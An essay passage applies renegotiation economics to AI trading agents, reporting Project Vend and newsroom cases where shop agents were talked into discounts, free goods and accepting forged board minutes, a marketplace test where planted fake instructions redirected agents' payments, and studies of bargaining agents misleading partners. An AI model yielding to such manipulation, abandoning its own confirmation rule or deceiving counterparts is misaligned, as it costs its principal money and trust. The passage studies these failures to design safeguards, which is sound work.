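Another remedy is for the lenient party to know less. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Contractual contingencies and renegotiation*, study an owner who insures a manager against a difficult task. Only the manager knows how easily he can delegate the work. The manager first buys equipment and then hires staff. To stop him from pretending that delegation is hard, the contract makes him hire too few people whenever he says it is. But his spending on equipment may already have shown the owner whether he is telling the truth. Understaffing is then wasteful, so they agree to drop it, and a manager who expects this is more tempted to pretend.

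If the owner never looks at the equipment, she learns nothing in time to renegotiate, so the original terms hold. Dewatripont and Maskin show that monitoring only the staff can therefore be better than monitoring both, provided staff are cheap enough compared with equipment. They mention a related result that lenders may gain from not watching a borrower closely, because it makes their refusal to refinance believable. A buyer's agent could protect itself in the same way by not asking about the supplier's costs, but after an unforeseen event it would know less about which changes were worth making.

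### Whether to ban renegotiation

If forgiveness and rescue do so much damage, the parties might prefer to rule out changes altogether. Dewatripont and Maskin give the usual argument that if the parties could have written every useful change into the original contract, renegotiation can only hurt them. Their example is a teacher who announces a test for Tuesday so that her pupils will study on Monday. By Tuesday the test has served its purpose and everyone would be happy to cancel it, so pupils who expect the cancellation don't study.

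The argument for banning renegotiation does not cover unforeseen events, so a ban is worthwhile only if they are rare. Suppose a ban made both agents more careful, which raised their joint gain by 2 per job. When the old output becomes useless, switching to the variant is worth 100 more to them than keeping the old terms. The ban then does more harm than good if such events happen in more than 2% of jobs. The agents cannot judge whether the rate exceeds 2%, because they have not thought of these events.

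Courts will not enforce such a ban. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote in 1919, "Those who make a contract, may unmake it", and the *Restatement*, an influential summary of American contract law, takes the same position. But the economists Maskin and Tirole argued that parties should be able to register a contract they cannot amend, and the legal scholar Christine Jolls argued that the law should let people commit themselves not to amend a contract.

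Schmitz (2005), in *Should Contractual Clauses that Forbid Renegotiation Always be Enforced?*, defends courts that refuse to enforce bans on renegotiation. He does not base this defense on incomplete contracts since, he argues, parties who know their contract is incomplete would not include a ban. That is right about gaps they know of, but it does not protect parties who wrongly believe that their contract covers everything, because they would see only the advantages of a ban. For unforeseen events, their mistake seems a better reason to leave bans unenforced than the one Schmitz gives.

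Schmitz's own reason concerns threats that enrich one side at the other's expense. In an example with numbers that fit his model, a client hires a contractor, who has no money of his own, for a two-stage job. Success in each stage is worth 50 to the client. Effort costs the contractor 10 per stage and raises the chance of success from 20% to 60%. The client can't see effort, so she has to offer a bonus of 25 for each success to make effort worthwhile for him. The contractor then works hard in both stages, and over the whole job the client gains 30 on average and he gains 10.

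The client can do slightly better with a threat. She announces that if the first stage fails, she will pay no bonus in the second. Success in the first stage now also gives the contractor a chance at the second bonus, so a first bonus of 20 is enough to get him to try. The client gains 31 and the contractor 5. Their combined gain falls from 40 to 36 because he stops trying after a failure.

The threat works only if the client can't take it back. After a failure, she would earn 15 from the second stage by restoring the bonus and only 10 by withholding it, and the contractor would agree to restore it. If a ban on renegotiation is legally unenforceable, the contractor won't believe the threat, and she might as well offer both bonuses from the start. The result depends on the contractor having no money. If he could pay for the job in advance, the two would choose whatever maximised their total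 and divide it as they liked. Schmitz also accepts that enforcing the ban is beneficial in other versions of the model.

Parties who cannot rely on a court could promise to pay an outsider a large sum if they ever renegotiate. Dewatripont and Maskin point out that the parties can bribe the outsider to let them off, and will do so whenever the contract requires something wasteful. A penalty of 200 would stop the data-processing agents from switching to the variant only if the outsider would refuse a bribe of 20. Dewatripont and Maskin suggest there may be a market for outsiders with a reputation for integrity. A program that cannot be bribed might fill this role for AI agents, but it would also hold them to the useless output.

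A ban on renegotiation is also unnecessary for many contracts. Evans and Reiche (2014), in *Contract Design and Non-Cooperative Renegotiation*, consider a seller who offers a menu of quantities and prices to a buyer whose needs she doesn't know. After seeing the order, she can offer a new menu, so she could exploit what the order reveals about how much the buyer wants the good. In equilibrium, the buyer prevents this by sometimes ordering less than it needs, randomizing so that the seller can do no better than offer the original menu again. The buyer then takes the quantity intended for it. The contract therefore has the same result with or without a ban, as long as the quantities on the menu do not rise too steeply with the buyer's need.

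### Agents that others can talk round

All these models assume that each side agrees to a change only when the change is good for it, but an AI agent may be persuaded to accept a change that is bad for its principal. Suppose the supplier's agent falsely claims that a new regulation has made the old output unusable and offers the variant at 140. The buyer's agent can refuse, but if it believes the claim and agrees, its principal loses 40 on a job that should have earned it 10.

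In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, and staff who bought from it could message it. In the first phase, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, customers persuaded the agent to issue many discount codes and to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave items away, including a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its employee discount, the agent announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

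For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled that of store credits, so some of the generosity had just moved there. Anthropic thinks the chief executive shared the shopkeeper's blind spots because both ran on the same model. Making the shopkeeper follow procedures, such as researching prices and delivery times before quoting them, helped more.

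The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes a rougher test, with nearly 70 journalists as customers. One reporter exchanged more than 140 messages with the first version of the agent before it announced two hours of free snacks. A colleague then accused the agent of breaking a made-up company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. The agent cut every price to zero, and the business was soon more than $1,000 in debt.

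The second version, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the chief executive, held firm until the first reporter produced forged minutes in which the board suspended the chief executive's powers and all sales for profit. The shopkeeper reported a likely fraud, and the chief executive rightly told it to accept nothing until one of four named people had confirmed the meeting. After the two agents discussed the matter further, the chief executive accepted the minutes, and everything was free again. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs suggested that the long history might have filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. Anthropic also said that this model had fewer guardrails than its public ones.

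The customers in both offices were playing, and nobody had signed a contract. But the forged minutes were a false claim that circumstances had changed, and they worked even though the agent had already recognised them as false.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market built at Microsoft, gives a more favourable picture of the same model. Agents for up to 100 customers looked for restaurants or building contractors among up to 300 businesses, which also had agents. In the manipulation tests, some businesses' descriptions contained fake awards, invented reviews, scares about competitors, or text posing as instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, but GPT-4o and two small open models did not, and fake instructions often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business.

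Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored false claims in a short business description but gave in to a persistent person with forged documents. The two tests also differed in other ways, including their instructions, so the length of the conversation may not explain the whole difference. But a test in which each false claim appears only once is probably weak evidence of how an agent will behave when it has to hold to its terms for weeks.

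*Magentic Marketplace* also found a weakness that can be exploited without lying. Every model favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, and almost never chose the third. In a renegotiation, this bias would give an advantage to whichever side suggested new terms first. After the event in the data-processing job, a buyer's agent that took the first acceptable offer would accept a price of 185 for the variant, because that would leave the buyer 5 better off than the old contract.

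Trading agents also deceive each other, though so far it has not helped them much. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, bargained over cheap groceries and household goods in 320 trials per model. Each side had a limit price, and in some trials only one side knew both limits. One of the five models, GPT-5.2, also rated the informed side's honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness. The averages were between 1.0 and 1.3, so the informed agents usually misled without quite lying. The uninformed agents were slightly too trusting.

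Yet the informed side did worse. When only the seller knew both limits, buyers took 58% to 70% of the gain, and when only the buyer knew them, sellers took 62% to 68%. The uninformed agents opened with ambitious demands, and the informed ones conceded. This pattern may not last, because Miceli-Barone and colleagues also found that training agents to earn more made them stronger bargainers and less honest.

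A lie can also hurt the agent that tells it. In one exchange reported in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 falsely claimed that it would lose money on an offer above that cost. The GPT-5.1 buyer, which valued the item at 26.6, took the claim into account in its later reasoning. The seller eventually rejected a price of 26, which would have earned it 3.6, and no trade took place.

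### Comparing the safeguards

The buyer's agent could treat the supplier's claim about the new regulation in several ways. The table gives the buyer's gain from each, assuming the old contract stays in force unless both agents agree to the variant at 140, or at 110 where a limit applies.

| Rule for the buyer's agent | Claim is false | Claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every claim | −40 | −40 |
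| Reject every claim | 10 | −90 |
| Accept only what an outside source confirms | 10 | −40 if a source covers the event, otherwise −90 |
| Raise the price by at most 20 | −10 | −10 |
| Ask the principal, at a cost of 5 | 5 | −45 |

The buyer loses 50 by accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one, so without any safeguard it should accept a claim only if the claim is more likely true than false.

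Evidence from outside the conversation is the best protection when it exists. If a supplier cites a new regulation, the agent can look it up in the official register instead of following the supplier's link. But the newsroom's agents had a rule that required outside confirmation, and they convinced themselves not to follow it. Ordinary code should therefore enforce the rule by blocking the change until the confirmation arrives. This will also block honest partners when no source can confirm their claims. Confirmation is more likely to be missing for an unforeseen event, because nobody will have arranged a source for it.

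A cap on the size of a single revision applies whether or not the claim behind it is true. In another exchange in *Who Should Know What?*, a GPT-5.1 buyer agreed to pay 55 for something worth 41.4 to it, and a built-in check blocked the trade, saving the buyer 13.6. In the data-processing job, a cap of 20 even improves the buyer's result when the claim is true, because the supplier would rather make the variant for 110 than the useless output for 90. But like any fixed limit, a cap can block a change that both sides want, such as a switch to the substitute that costs 95 to make and needs a price of at least 125.

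A cap also has to cover every kind of concession. In the newsroom, a limit of $80 on each order did not stop the agent from setting its prices to zero, and Anthropic's chief executive agent replaced discounts with refunds. A partner could also ask for several small revisions in a row, so the cap should apply to their total.

Delay is useful mainly because it leaves time for other checks. A fresh copy of the agent could review the proposal using only the contract and the evidence, without seeing the 140 messages that wore down the original. Waiting achieves less if the same agent decides and the partner can keep talking to it, as the return of the discount codes suggests. Waiting can also reduce the benefit of a revision. If the variant loses 2 in value each day, a five-day wait loses 10 of the 40 it could bring.

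*Magentic Marketplace* recommends keeping people in control of high-stakes transactions. Approval works only if principals can recognise a bad deal, and they may not be able to. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded the belongings of 69 employees without asking them to approve anything, and made 186 deals in the main run. In parallel runs, some people were represented by Claude Opus 4.5 and others by the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Yet people rated both models' deals as equally fair, and of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. A principal should therefore see the original terms, the claimed reason for the change and the amount they would lose, as well as the new deal.

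The approver also needs a reason to refuse. In the newsroom's first version, a reporter had to approve every purchase, but the agent still acquired a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

The safeguards work better together. Suppose one claim in ten is false and a review by the principal costs 5. If the agent can accept increases of up to 20 on its own, false claims cost an average of 2 per claim, which is less than the review. At a price of 140, false claims cost an average of 5, so from about that price a review is worth its cost even if it only catches false claims. The agents could therefore require the buyer's agent to ask its principal about any increase above the cap, and the principal could then approve the substitute that needs a price of 125.
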